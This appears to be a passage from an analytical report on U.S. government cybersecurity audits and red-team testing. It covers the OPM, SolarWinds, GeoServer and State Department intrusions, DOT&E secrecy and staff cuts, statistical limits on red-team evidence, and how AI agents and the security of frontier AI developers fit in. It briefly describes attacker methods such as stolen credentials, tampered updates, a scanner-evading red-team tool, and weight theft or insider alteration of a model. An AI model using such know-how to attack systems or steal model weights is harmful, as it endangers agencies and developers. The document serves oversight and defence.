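The finding that drew most attention after the breach was about authorizations. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) reported that 21 systems had been due for authorization that year and that 11 of them had missed the deadline. Two of the 11 were support systems that hosted more than 65 percent of the systems OPM itself operated. Two others belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. (The inspector general's own office was a co-owner of another.)

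This finding came too late to predict the theft. The auditors had stopped worrying about authorizations in fiscal 2012, the year the first known intrusion began, and raised the problem again only after the background files had been stolen. The published audit names the offices that owned the 11 systems but not the systems themselves. Neither Krebs on Security nor Nextgov traces any step of the attack to a missing authorization.

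OPM's auditors later acknowledged, in a passage quoted in GovCon Wire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017), that a system without an authorization is not necessarily insecure. The same article shows that an authorization could also be weak evidence of security, because the assessors in OPM's hurried "sprint" to review its systems did not have enough accurate information to judge the risk.

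Other findings fit the attack only loosely. In 2014, the auditors scanned a sample of servers and found that many were missing patches. They also found that OPM had no complete list of its servers and databases, and that some of its own vulnerability scans skipped servers or did not work properly. No public account shows that the attackers got in through an unpatched flaw. The second intruder did not need one, but how the first got in remains unclear, so patching may have mattered there. A complete list of servers might have helped OPM search for other intruders before the expulsion in May, but nobody has shown that it would have.

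In its summary, the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders failed to heed their inspector general's repeated recommendations. That criticism is fair on authentication, but it is less fair to treat every ignored recommendation as a missed chance to stop the theft. For example, the auditors advised OPM in November 2014 to consider shutting down unauthorized systems. OPM shut down none, but shutting them all down would have taken most of its systems offline, and the intruders had already stolen the background files.

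Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the report played down the role of contractors. That role also affects whether earlier findings could have predicted the breach, because the intruder used credentials stolen from KeyPoint, a contractor. The 2014 auditors found that several security agreements for contractor-run systems had expired, but an audit of OPM's own program was unlikely to reveal that an intruder had a contractor's password.

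### How common the same weaknesses were

GAO's *Federal Information Security* (2015) counts the weaknesses that GAO, inspectors general and the agencies themselves reported at 24 large agencies. In fiscal 2013, the last full year before the KeyPoint log-in, all 24 had weaknesses in managing security, 23 were behind on patches or running outdated software, and 19 had trouble verifying who their users were. As a guide to where a breach would occur, the patching finding narrowed the field only from 24 agencies to 23.

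The narrower finding about identity cards was more useful. OMB's table for fiscal 2013 shows nine of the 24 agencies, including OPM, at zero percent. Picking one of those nine at random would have given a 1 in 9 chance of choosing OPM, compared with 1 in 24 for a guess among all the agencies. But the finding did not distinguish OPM from the other eight, and another six agencies were between 1 and 9 percent, which is hardly safer.

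Judged by its overall score, OPM would have seemed more secure than the average agency. OMB turned the inspectors general's answers about each agency's security program into a percentage, and OPM scored 83 percent in fiscal 2013, against an average of 76. Twelve of the 23 agencies with scores did worse, and Housing and Urban Development got 29. In its own reports, OPM claimed 97 percent on OMB's measure of continuous monitoring, which covers how well an agency keeps track of its equipment and security flaws. The average was 81. A year later OPM claimed 97 percent again, but its auditors found that it had no complete list of its servers.

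| Finding at OPM | Published before the KeyPoint log-in? | Part of the attackers' path? | How common in fiscal 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity cards required | Yes | Yes | 9 of 24 agencies at zero percent |
| Weak security management | Yes | Too general to say | 24 of 24 |
| Late patching | In the November 2014 audit | Not shown | 23 of 24 |
| Systems without authorization | Reported in 2010, then dropped until November 2014 | Not shown | No comparable count |

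The OPM breach alone is very little evidence that the identity card measure predicts breaches, and another breach from the same period fits the overall score better. In October 2013, a breach at the Food and Drug Administration exposed personal data from 14,000 user accounts. Its parent department, Health and Human Services, was among the better agencies on identity cards, at 66 percent, but had one of the lowest overall scores, at 43 percent. The card measure would have flagged OPM but not Health and Human Services, and the overall score would have done the reverse.

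The comparison is also uncertain because nobody knows which agencies avoided a breach. OPM itself would have counted as an agency without a breach for about 20 months after July 2012. Some of the other eight agencies without cards may also have had intruders they never found. If so, the card finding predicted breaches better than it appears to.

From incident reports, OMB estimated that strong authentication was relevant to, or could have prevented, 52 percent of civilian agencies' cyber incidents in fiscal 2014. The estimate is generous because it counts all malicious software and all improper use of systems. It is still a good argument for requiring cards everywhere, which doesn't depend on knowing where the next breach will be.

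### SolarWinds and the tampered update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and inserted malicious code into Orion updates while the company was building them. SolarWinds then signed the updates with its digital certificate as usual, and customers began installing them in the spring of 2020. Once installed, the code waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers from inside the customer's network.

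SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the code. The attackers pursued only a small fraction of them, including nine federal agencies. The operation became public in December 2020, after the security firm FireEye discovered it while investigating a breach of its own network.

The usual finding about late patching would have been a misleading predictor of the SolarWinds intrusion. An agency that installed updates promptly, as auditors had urged for years, was more likely to receive the malicious code than one that did not.

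GAO's review of supply-chain practices at 23 civilian agencies was much more relevant to the SolarWinds intrusion. GAO looked for seven basic practices, including reviewing a supplier before buying from it and checking for compromised products before using them. None of the 23 agencies had fully adopted all seven, and 14 had adopted none. But GAO published the review on December 15, 2020, two days after the news of the intrusion. It had completed a restricted version in October, about seven months after the first tampered updates went out.

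The review also found that every agency fell short, so that finding couldn't have helped an official judge which were at greater risk. Even if all nine victims were among the 23 agencies, the official would have put each agency's risk at 9 in 23 with or without it. A better test would compare the 14 agencies that had none of the practices with the rest. But the practices might not have helped, because the update came from an established supplier and had a valid signature.

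An earlier finding did explain why the government's intrusion detection system missed the SolarWinds attack. Civilian agencies share this system, called EINSTEIN, which examines traffic entering and leaving their networks. In January 2016 GAO reported that EINSTEIN compared traffic with known attack patterns but did not look for departures from normal behavior. OMB had already acknowledged, in its report for fiscal 2014, that attackers commonly get around tools that rely on known patterns. The SolarWinds code was new, so EINSTEIN had no pattern to match. GAO had identified this weakness almost five years earlier, but because the agencies shared the system, no one could have used the finding to predict which of them the attackers would choose.

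GAO's January 2022 review of the government's response describes problems similar to those in the OPM case. Agencies shared information slowly, and investigators had uneven evidence because some agencies had kept more data than others. Auditors had reported gaps in monitoring at 19 of the 24 large agencies in fiscal 2014. Such findings predicted fairly well how much investigators could reconstruct after an intrusion, though they were a poor guide to where intruders would strike.

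### Whether red teams had tried a supplier

In the public accounts from GAO, DOT&E and CISA discussed earlier, no red team entered a network through a vendor's tampered update. GAO's 2018 review of weapon systems did not look in depth at the security of contractors' facilities. In one of the tests it described, the contractor's network was off limits.

Red teams had come closer to predicting what the attackers would do once inside. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2019 the teams used stolen credentials to move across military networks. The SolarWinds attackers used stolen and forged credentials to reach some victims' e-mail in the cloud. An agency that had practiced finding an intruder with valid credentials would have been better prepared, even if it had never considered Orion as a way in.

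### Two later intrusions

In July 2024, intruders entered a civilian agency's network through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps. The developers had disclosed the flaw 11 days earlier. Four days after the break-in, CISA added it to the list of flaws that agencies must patch. According to CISA's September 2025 advisory, the intruders spent three weeks in the network before the agency noticed. The agency's security software had raised an alert earlier, but staff did not review its alerts continuously, and one affected server had no such software.

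CISA's red team had already found the same problem with unreviewed alerts in its 2023 SILENTSHIELD assessment. CISA had only just published that result by July 11, 2024, the day of the GeoServer break-in. It names neither agency, and they may be the same one. The finding therefore predicted how the defense would fail, but not which agency would be breached. A record of overdue patches could not have identified the agency either, because the GeoServer patch was not yet overdue.

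A 2023 intrusion at the State Department tests the ratings more directly. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge tokens that gave them access to e-mail accounts at State, the Commerce Department and other organizations. As with SolarWinds, the decisive weakness was at a supplier, outside the scope of an agency's own audit. State's inspector general had rated the department's detection at level 2 of 5 in fiscal 2022. Yet in June 2023 State's analysts noticed unusual access to its mailboxes through an alert they had written, and told Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion.

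## What is classified and what is published

In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E said the latest F-22 software it had evaluated was "not operationally suitable", partly because Air Force mechanics still relied on the manufacturer's staff to diagnose hardware failures. It put the cyber results for the same software in a classified report. Public reports on weapons testing often say that testers attacked a system, and sometimes whether it passed, but seldom what the attackers did. Since July 30, 2026, the Pentagon has also restricted access to the annual reports.

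### From the red team's log to the public

The government classifies information whose release could damage national security, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may read it. Controlled unclassified information is less restricted, but agencies may share it only with people who need it for official work.

In the invented test at the supply depot, the red team cut the day's completed orders by 40 percent. The table shows how much of that result might remain at each stage. Real documents vary, and not every result goes through all of these stages.

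| Document | Readers | What it might contain | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team's log | The testers | Every command, password and time | – |
| Classified report | The depot's commander, the program office, DOT&E | The route in, the flaws, the response times | Most of the failed attempts |
| Classified briefing | Members of Congress and cleared staff | The 40 percent loss and its main causes | The detail needed for repairs |
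| Controlled version | Officials and contractors with a work reason | "Weak passwords let a red team disrupt orders" | The size of the loss and the component at fault |
| Annual report | Anyone, until July 2026 | "DOT&E assessed cyber survivability in a classified report" | The result |

DOT&E has repeatedly kept details of the F-22's cyber test results out of its public reports. The fiscal 2022 edition of its *F-22A* reports that the first in a series of software releases had "one cyber survivability issue", with the details in a classified report. For the second release, DOT&E referred readers to a classified report of March 2024. For the third, *F-22A* in the March 2026 report names two components that testers examined, the identification transponder and the Link 16 data link. DOT&E considered the testing adequate to determine survivability, so it presumably reached a verdict, but the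 public can't tell whether the Air Force fixed the issue from 2022.

DOT&E's *EA-37B Compass Call Rehost* covers a jet that attacks enemy electronics. The Air Force finished the jet's operational test in July 2025 and planned to decide on full fielding between October and December. In its annual report, submitted to Congress on March 13, DOT&E (2026) reported that it was still waiting for the final test data it needed for its classified evaluation.

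Public summaries of favorable findings can also leave out important detail. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat*, DOT&E condensed a classified report on the F-15's electronic defenses into a verdict that included "cyber survivable in the environment in which it was tested". Without a description of that environment, a reader can't tell how hard the test was.

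Some results are missing because testing was incomplete or never took place, not because they are classified. DOT&E has not reached a verdict on the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture because nobody collected enough data. A cyber test on an actual F-22, planned for April 2025, did not take place because of scheduling conflicts. Inside Defense reported that during a 2017 flight test of the system that defends the United States against long-range missiles, the Missile Defense Agency kept cyber assessors away from important parts of the system.

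### What other offices withhold

GAO withheld the names of weapons in its 2018 review and deliberately kept some examples vague. CISA doesn't name the organizations its red team tests, but it describes the attacks step by step. Inspectors general name the agency and usually say less than CISA about how an attacker would get in.

| Publisher | Names the organization or system? | Describes the attack? |
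|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Usually names a weapon, seldom a command | Rarely |
| GAO, 2018 review | No | In short examples |
| CISA's red-team advisories | No | In detail |
| Inspectors general | Yes, though not always the computer system | Sometimes |

CISA's approach is the most useful to people defending other networks, because they can check for the same unprotected backup files or forgotten passwords. But Congress can't ask an unnamed agency whether it has fixed these problems. When the Interior Department's inspector general reported weak passwords at the department, anyone could ask whether they had been fixed.

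### The case for secrecy

The best reason to withhold a result is that the flaw has not been fixed. At the civilian agency that CISA tested in 2023, code for exploiting a flaw in the web server became widely available before the agency had patched it, and a weapon program may need much longer to install a patch. This supports delaying publication until the flaw is fixed, but it supports permanent secrecy only if the flaw is built so deeply into a weapon that it will last as long as the weapon does.

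Testers also need staff to be candid, and staff may reveal fewer of a system's weaknesses if they expect to see them in the news. Organizations that volunteer for tests could refuse the next one. CISA tests infrastructure operators only at their request, and the Pentagon's disclosure program for contractors promises companies anonymity. But there is no public count of organizations that turned down a test for fear of publicity, so the size of this effect is a guess. The argument is also weaker for major weapons, because the law requires operational testing of them even if their managers object to the publicity.

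### The case for publication

The evidence is mixed on whether publishing findings pressures officials to make repairs, as supporters of publication expect. OPM's auditors published their warnings about log-ins before the 2014 theft, but the agency did not act in time. Military commands usually improved after receiving private recommendations from DOT&E. Follow-up visits seem to matter more than publicity. However, outsiders can't check the commands' improvements, because the evidence comes from the office that ran the assessments.

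The case for publication is stronger when officials are deciding whether to buy something. In February 2024, DOT&E (2024) completed a report on the F-35 fighter to inform the decision on full-rate production. It found serious shortcomings, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead* reports that the public saw the findings only later, when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, posted a redacted version. Earlier publication might not have changed the decision, but voters and most members of Congress would have known what the Pentagon was accepting.

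Other programs can learn from results even when names are left out. Any engineer could use DOT&E's 2013 list of the most common serious flaws, but an attacker could learn very little from it about a particular weapon.

### From trimmed reports to restricted ones

In December 2021, DOT&E planned to split its annual report into a public version with some sensitive content removed and a complete, controlled version for Congress and the Pentagon. Raymond O'Toole, then the acting director, said the split was meant to keep details of test evaluations from adversaries, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD to Redact Delicate Info in Public Document on System Testing* (2021). The public still received yearly chapters on the commands, but could not see what the office had cut.

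On July 30, 2026, Amy Henninger, the current director, went much further by putting 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a log-in that requires a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Earlier that year, officials had also blocked the public release of GAO's annual F-35 report by labeling it controlled unclassified information.

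The worry about combining facts is reasonable. Someone who reads several years of F-22 entries learns more than from any one of them, including which components testers examined and which test never took place. But restricting the old reports now is unlikely to keep them from a foreign intelligence service, which has had up to 25 years to copy them. POGO (2026) also found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on August 17 for anyone with the direct addresses, and it has posted its own copies. An official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a secure network, but did not deny that the old addresses worked.

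Taking down the reports also appears to conflict with the law. Section 139 requires an unclassified version of the annual report, and POGO cites a second statute that requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. The department took the reports down once before, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but only briefly, and it still gave news organizations printed copies.

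In a letter of August 12, published by Warren's office (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, demanded that the reports be restored and asked for answers by August 26. Readers still needed the card on August 31, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

### The cut to DOT&E's staff

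The office was already much smaller because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered it cut on May 27, 2025, to 30 civilians, with at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended its contractor support within a week, though the office could request some again after 60 days. The stated reasons were that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

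The cut to 30 civilians was a reduction of between 63 and 76 percent, depending on the starting figure. Warren and Norcross, citing GAO, give 126 authorized civilian positions before the cut, but the rows of the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 82 civilians at work, which is consistent with either figure if some positions were vacant.

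GAO's table also shows that part of the cut did not last:

| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows in GAO's table | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The program that sends red teams into military commands had thus regained four of its five lost positions within months. That is reassuring about the program's size, but the table doesn't show whether the same people returned, so the program may still have lost experience.

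Oversight of weapons shrank more. The number of programs on DOT&E's list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the drop occurred because DOT&E merged some entries and removed others after a review. But GAO concluded that the office had less capacity to oversee even the remaining 173. In passages quoted in the letter, staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, or programs outside their expertise. They also lost access for about two months to the central store of test data, which a contractor manages. They had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work, and many of the cyber results are classified.

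Supporters of the cut have a case that slow testing can delay equipment troops need. Former senior defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* said the cut could get equipment to troops sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight. Congress has mostly sided with the office. Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. According to the August letter, as of May 2026 the department had not justified the cut or supplied the analysis Congress required.

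### What the fiscal 2025 report still contains

The March 2026 report came out about six weeks after the legal deadline. It has entries on dozens of weapons, a chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program, the full oversight list, and comments from the service secretaries. DOT&E published 43 reports during the year, 28 of them evaluations of particular systems. Of the 26 evaluations that covered the adequacy of testing, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The shortcomings it lists include restrictions that kept cyber testers from accessing some networks and subsystems.

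This is little evidence of the staff cut's effect, because the cut came eight months into fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2026 report will be the first to cover a full year with the smaller staff.

The report also combines survivability results across its entries. DOT&E assessed 12 systems and found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The main cause of the failures was cyber vulnerability, though the verdicts also cover physical and other threats. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had found 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent. The rise to 50 percent may be chance. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 randomly chosen systems would be survivable about 12 percent of the time.

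### How selective publication biases a rate

Suppose red teams run 100 tests and reach their objective in 60. If only some of the results are published, the published success rate may be higher or lower than 60%.

| What the office publishes | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Mostly dramatic break-ins | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Mostly tests that revealed no live flaws | 10 | 30 | 25% |

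Let *s* be the true success rate, *a* the chance that the office publishes a success, and *b* the chance that it publishes a failure. The success rate among published results is then *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). This equals the true rate when *a* and *b* are equal, even if both are small, so a random 5 percent of results would be a better guide than 40 percent chosen because they are interesting or harmless.

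Selective publication and classification bias the public US record in opposite directions. GAO chose examples to illustrate problems, and CISA published three cases in which its team took over the domain, although it says only that this happens in "most" of its engagements. These choices make red teams look more successful. Classifying unfixed flaws makes them look less successful, because findings of serious flaws are more likely to be withheld. Nobody outside the government knows which effect is larger, so readers can't correct a success rate computed from the public cases.

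Totals that include the classified tests avoid much of this problem, and DOT&E's survivability count probably includes them. But that count covers only 12 verdicts in a year with 28 system evaluations. If each evaluation covered a different system, the share that was survivable could be anywhere from 21 percent, if none of the other 16 systems was survivable, to 79 percent, if all of them were. For cyber attacks, DOT&E could also publish how many adversarial assessments it oversaw each year and in how many the red team reached its objective, without naming a weapon or a command.

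## What a red team's success says about real attackers

Even a complete public count of successful tests would show only how often red teams succeed. Readers would still have to infer how a foreign intelligence service would do against the same systems. If a red team with modest skill gets in within a week, a better attacker with more time probably can too, but if the red team fails, the better attacker might still succeed.

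### A floor for some attackers, a ceiling for others

Here, an attacker is stronger than a red team if the attacker can do everything the team can, at least as well. In the example of the invented supply depot, a moderate-tier team tries to divert a shipment.

| The team's result | A weaker attacker | A stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Diverts the shipment | Might or might not manage it | Could probably do the same |
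| Fails | Would probably fail too | Might still succeed |

If moderate-tier teams divert the shipment in 60 percent of tests, stronger attackers should succeed at least that often and weaker ones no more often. This assumes that the real attacker starts from the same position as the red team, has the same goal and accepts the same risk of getting caught. Tests often violate at least one of these assumptions.

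### Advantages that testers have

A red team that gets a clerk's password from the exercise controllers (a "white card") tests only the part of an attack that follows the break-in. Suppose such a team reaches the order database in 80 percent of tests, and an outsider has a 10 percent chance of getting into the depot's network in any given month. The outsider's chance of doing both in a month is 8 percent. Over a year of monthly attempts, the chance of success at least once is about 72 percent for getting into the network and 63 percent for reaching the database. This is the arithmetic behind DOT&E's view that a persistent adversary will probably get through any perimeter. It assumes that the monthly attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances if every attempt fails for the same lasting reason.

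Testers may also know things that an outsider doesn't, which is why some of the program officials GAO interviewed discounted the results. Officials at one program objected that the testers had asked for design details, and thought a test was unrealistic if the program office had to point out its own problem areas. Test organizations and NSA considered the extra information a fair substitute for a real attacker's time and money.

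Evidence from real thefts supports the testers. In fiscal 2018, red-team members helped DOT&E work out how an adversary could combine documents already stolen from defense contractors to plan a better attack. A year later, DOT&E reported that breaches at contractors for several major programs had exposed extensive information that would help an adversary degrade important systems. A foreign intelligence service may therefore already have the design documents that the officials thought made the test unfair.

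But the officials are right that real attackers may lack some of the help a red team gets. A stolen document may describe an old version of the software, and few outsiders would have a current list of a weapon's unpatched flaws. Test reports would be more useful if they stated, for each piece of information the team received, whether an adversary is known to have it or could plausibly get it.

GAO treats cyber risk as a combination of the threat (an attacker's intent and capabilities), the vulnerabilities and the consequences. A red team's success shows little about real attackers' intent, because the test's organizers usually choose the target. Agencies with the same vulnerability may not appeal equally to attackers. In 2013, nine of the 24 large agencies did not require identity cards for log-ins, but they did not all hold data like the background-check files of 21.5 million people.

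Finally, a red team loses little if it is caught. If the depot's watch officer catches the team, the team records the time and the exercise goes on. A foreign service could lose its tools and months of work, and might face retaliation, so it may pass up an attack that a red team would try. How much this caution protects anyone is uncertain, because the director of national intelligence testified in 2017 that some adversaries were still not deterred from spying or even from attacks in cyberspace. In a war, the fear of getting caught would probably matter much less.

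### Limits that make testers weaker

Most weapon tests last days or weeks, and one team in GAO's 2018 review had only 41 hours. By contrast, the second OPM intruder had 343 days before the agency noticed anything. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had begun running more long assessments, which DOT&E judged "far better" at imitating a nation-state.

The weapon testers also mostly imitated attackers below the advanced tier, and they could not use some routes, such as one contractor's network. Several tests restricted or simulated the weapon's links to other systems. Real attackers use such links, as the SolarWinds intrusion showed. Suppliers still needed more testing in fiscal 2025, when DOT&E recommended cyber assessments of supply chains and of "software factories", where the military's software is built.

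A red team's success under these limits is still good evidence that a real attacker could succeed. If a team takes over a weapon in 41 hours without touching the contractor's network, an attacker with a year and no such rule can presumably do it too. A failure is weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the team may have run out of time or the only open route may have been forbidden.

A red team's advantages, such as starting with access, make its success weaker evidence of what a real attacker could do, but they also make its failure more reassuring. At two military headquarters in fiscal 2022, red teams could not break in, or could not move around the network even when they started with access. An outsider of the same skill, without that access, would have done no better.

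The strongest public evidence therefore comes from tests in which the red team succeeded with little help or failed despite a lot of it. Testers had little help in several of the break-ins GAO described, where they looked up default passwords on the internet. The same is true of most of CISA's SILENTSHIELD operation, in which the team got in through an unpatched server and phishing. The evidence is weaker when an exercise team takes over access that another team gained months earlier.

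### How far red teams lag behind nation-states

A red team's failure to break in is also less reassuring if the team is less skilled than real attackers, and DOT&E has reported for years that its red teams fall short of the best foreign hackers.

The red teams had too much work. Demand for them had already more than doubled when Congress, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016, ordered cyber assessments of all major weapon systems, and DOT&E expected the order to increase demand further. In fiscal 2018, the Army's Threat Systems Management Office red team alone took part in more than 200 events, or about four a week. It met its goals for portraying the adversary in most of them, but DOT&E found that it needed more time in a growing number of cases.

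Many of the most skilled operators were leaving for commercial jobs that paid more or involved less travel. No red team was available for several assessments that year. DOT&E warned in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, that test agencies and red teams did not have enough experienced people for the number and complexity of tests expected from fiscal 2019 onward.

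| Fiscal year | DOT&E on imitating advanced attackers | DOT&E on the people who do it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A gap remains between red teams and advanced attackers | Numerous losses of master-level operators |
| 2019 | The gap with nation-states is widening, and no team can routinely work at their level | Skills at several certified teams have atrophied |
| 2023 | Teams need more resources to imitate increasingly advanced threats | Many experienced operators lost over several years; recovery will take many more |
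| 2025 | Testers need sustained investment to imitate threats that use new technology, including AI | The department must recruit, train and keep specialists, including in cyber operations |

The fiscal 2025 remarks are about weapons testing in general, so they don't show whether the gap between red teams and nation-states had narrowed or widened since 2023. That year, DOT&E also completed a review and plan for Congress on the department's red teams.

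The problem was most serious in fiscal 2019. DOT&E could no longer use several NSA-certified teams effectively, and it wasn't clear whether they would keep their certification. The loss mattered because DOT&E lists only eight certified teams as taking part in that year's tests and assessments. It sent experts to help the weakened teams recover. In more than 60 operational tests across 36 weapon programs, DOT&E found that most of the simulated threats were much more limited than an advanced adversary, and it pointed out that the Pentagon does not buy its most expensive weapons to counter moderate threats.

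Secrecy adds to the gap. DOT&E explained in its fiscal 2023 chapter that intelligence agencies classify some of what they know about foreign hackers' methods so highly that test teams can't fully imitate those methods. As a result, defenders may never practice against an attack that their own government already knows about.

DOT&E has tried to close the gap by borrowing experts from national laboratories, universities and industry. It has also supported a tool that changes the recognizable traces of a red team's software, so that virus scanners are less likely to detect it. The deep staff cut of May 2025, which GAO (2026) reviewed, was at DOT&E itself, not at the red teams, which belong to the services and other agencies.

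The office has an interest in stressing the gap, because it funds red teams and regularly asks for more money for them, and it hasn't published a measurement of the gap. But admitting the gap makes the office's own tests look weaker, and the departures of skilled operators are hard to dismiss.

Red teams had more trouble getting in and keeping access in both fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2025, so attackers at or below the teams' level could do less. If the gap between the teams and the strongest attackers widened, the risk from those attackers could still have risen over the same years. DOT&E estimated in 2018 that defenses were not improving faster than potential adversaries.

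### What ten tests can show

Suppose ten equally skilled red teams attack ten equally defended depots and all ten succeed. The true success rate could still be below 100 percent. If it were 74 percent, all ten would succeed about 5 percent of the time, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. At any lower rate, ten successes would be even less likely. A statistician would therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is above about 74 percent. If all ten teams failed, the statistician would conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below about 26 percent.

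For *n* tests, the lower limit after *n* successes is 0.05^(1/*n*), and the upper limit after no successes is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Comparable tests | If all succeed, the true rate is above | If none succeed, the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 16 | 83% | 17% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

(These are one-sided limits. The stricter two-sided convention gives about 69 and 31 percent for ten tests.)

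CISA's team took over the Windows domain in all three of its published cases. CISA chose which cases to publish, but even a random sample of three would show only that the true success rate is above 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. DOT&E assessed 16 exercises for mission effects in fiscal 2025. If the red teams had failed in all 16, their true success rate could still have been as high as 17 percent at the same confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row, which is more than three years of exercises at that pace.

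The limits hold only if the tests are comparable and nobody selected them by their results. If all ten depots use the same label printer with the same default password, ten successes are closer to one finding repeated ten times, and a depot with a different printer may be much safer. If there were 20 tests and an office published only the ten successes, the lower limit for all 20 would be about 30 percent, less than half of what a reader would calculate from the published results.

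Programs that avoid testing can cause a similar error in the other direction. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the military departments could use the "middle tier" pathway, a faster way of buying weapons, to get around certain testing requirements. If the programs with the weakest security are the most eager to avoid testing, the test results will make programs as a whole look more secure than they are.

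Even a large, fair sample shows only how often teams at one level succeed under one set of rules. In fiscal 2019, most of the teams were at a moderate level or lower.

### How AI changes the inference

The threat tiers can rank attackers because skilled hackers are scarce. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps toward a goal, could give a weak attacker some of the skills it lacks, such as customizing malicious software.

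DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2018 chapter that automation, "and even artificial intelligence", was beginning to change cyber operations profoundly. It recommended automated attack tools to make up for the shortage of red teams and allow continuous testing. In fiscal 2023, it began a project to find tools that would automate red teams' current tasks, possibly including AI that helps plan and carry out an assessment. Attackers can automate the same tasks.

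If new tools make weaker attackers more capable, a success by a moderate-tier team should worry a system's owner more than it used to, because more attackers could repeat it. A failure also goes out of date faster. Suppose a moderate-tier team failed at the depot in 2023. The depot's commander could reasonably conclude that weaker attackers would fail too. By 2026, some of those attackers may have tools that make them stronger than the 2023 team was, so the commander could no longer assume they would fail, even if nothing at the depot has changed.

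AI also makes it easier to repeat an attack. If testers built a copy of the depot's network on a cyber range and ran an AI agent against it ten times, restoring the network after each run, the runs would be far more comparable than ten exercises at ten headquarters. Suppose the agent reached the order database twice. If its true success rate were 20 percent, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But with a sample of only ten runs, the true rate could be as low as about 4 percent, which would lower that chance to about 31 percent.

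An attacker on the depot's real network might not get ten attempts. If the first failure sets off an alarm and the defenders shut the attacker out, the chance of success stays at 20 percent. A test on a range without active defenders can't show how many attempts the attacker would get. To find out, testers would have to put defenders on the range and record how many of the agent's failed runs they noticed. The range may also lack the clerks who fall for phishing e-mails and the forgotten files that helped CISA's team, so the result could overstate or understate a real attacker's chances.

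Results from an AI agent are also hard to apply to human attackers, and vice versa. An agent might check thousands of machines for a known flaw much faster than a human team, yet be worse at winning an employee's trust over several weeks. In that case neither is stronger in every respect, so the agent's success or failure doesn't show whether humans would succeed. An owner who expects attackers to combine the two would need a test in which human red-teamers use the agent as a tool.

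## How the security of AI developers is tested today

Several governments now test what the most advanced ("frontier") AI models can do. But as of late November 2026, no government appears to have published the result of a red-team attack on the network of a company that develops these models. Developers test their own security or pay others to do it. The laws and pledges of 2025 and 2026 call for safeguards, documents and outside audits, but none clearly allows a government to attack developers' systems to test those safeguards.

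### Testing a model and testing a company

Suppose an AI company keeps the weights of its newest model in a rented data center. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Testers could ask very different questions about this company.

| Question | What testers would do | What they are testing |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help a criminal break into a bank? | Give it hacking tasks on a closed network | The model |
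| Could a user get around the model's safeguards? | Send it deceptive requests | The model |
| Could an outsider steal the weights? | Break into the company and try to copy the weights out | The company |
| Could an employee secretly alter the model? | Start from an engineer's account and try to change the training data | The company |

The term "red teaming" covers both tests of an AI model and tests of its developer's security, so a headline about a government red-teaming an AI developer may mean only that officials tested its model. How capable a model is at hacking doesn't show how well the developer protects it. The results of a model test can still help the developer decide how much protection the weights need, because a thief gains more from a more capable model.

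### RAND's security levels

The security of AI model weights is commonly measured against *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation and defines a security level to match each.

| Security level | Attackers the defenses should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
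| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organizations |
| SL5 | The same organizations' highest-priority operations |

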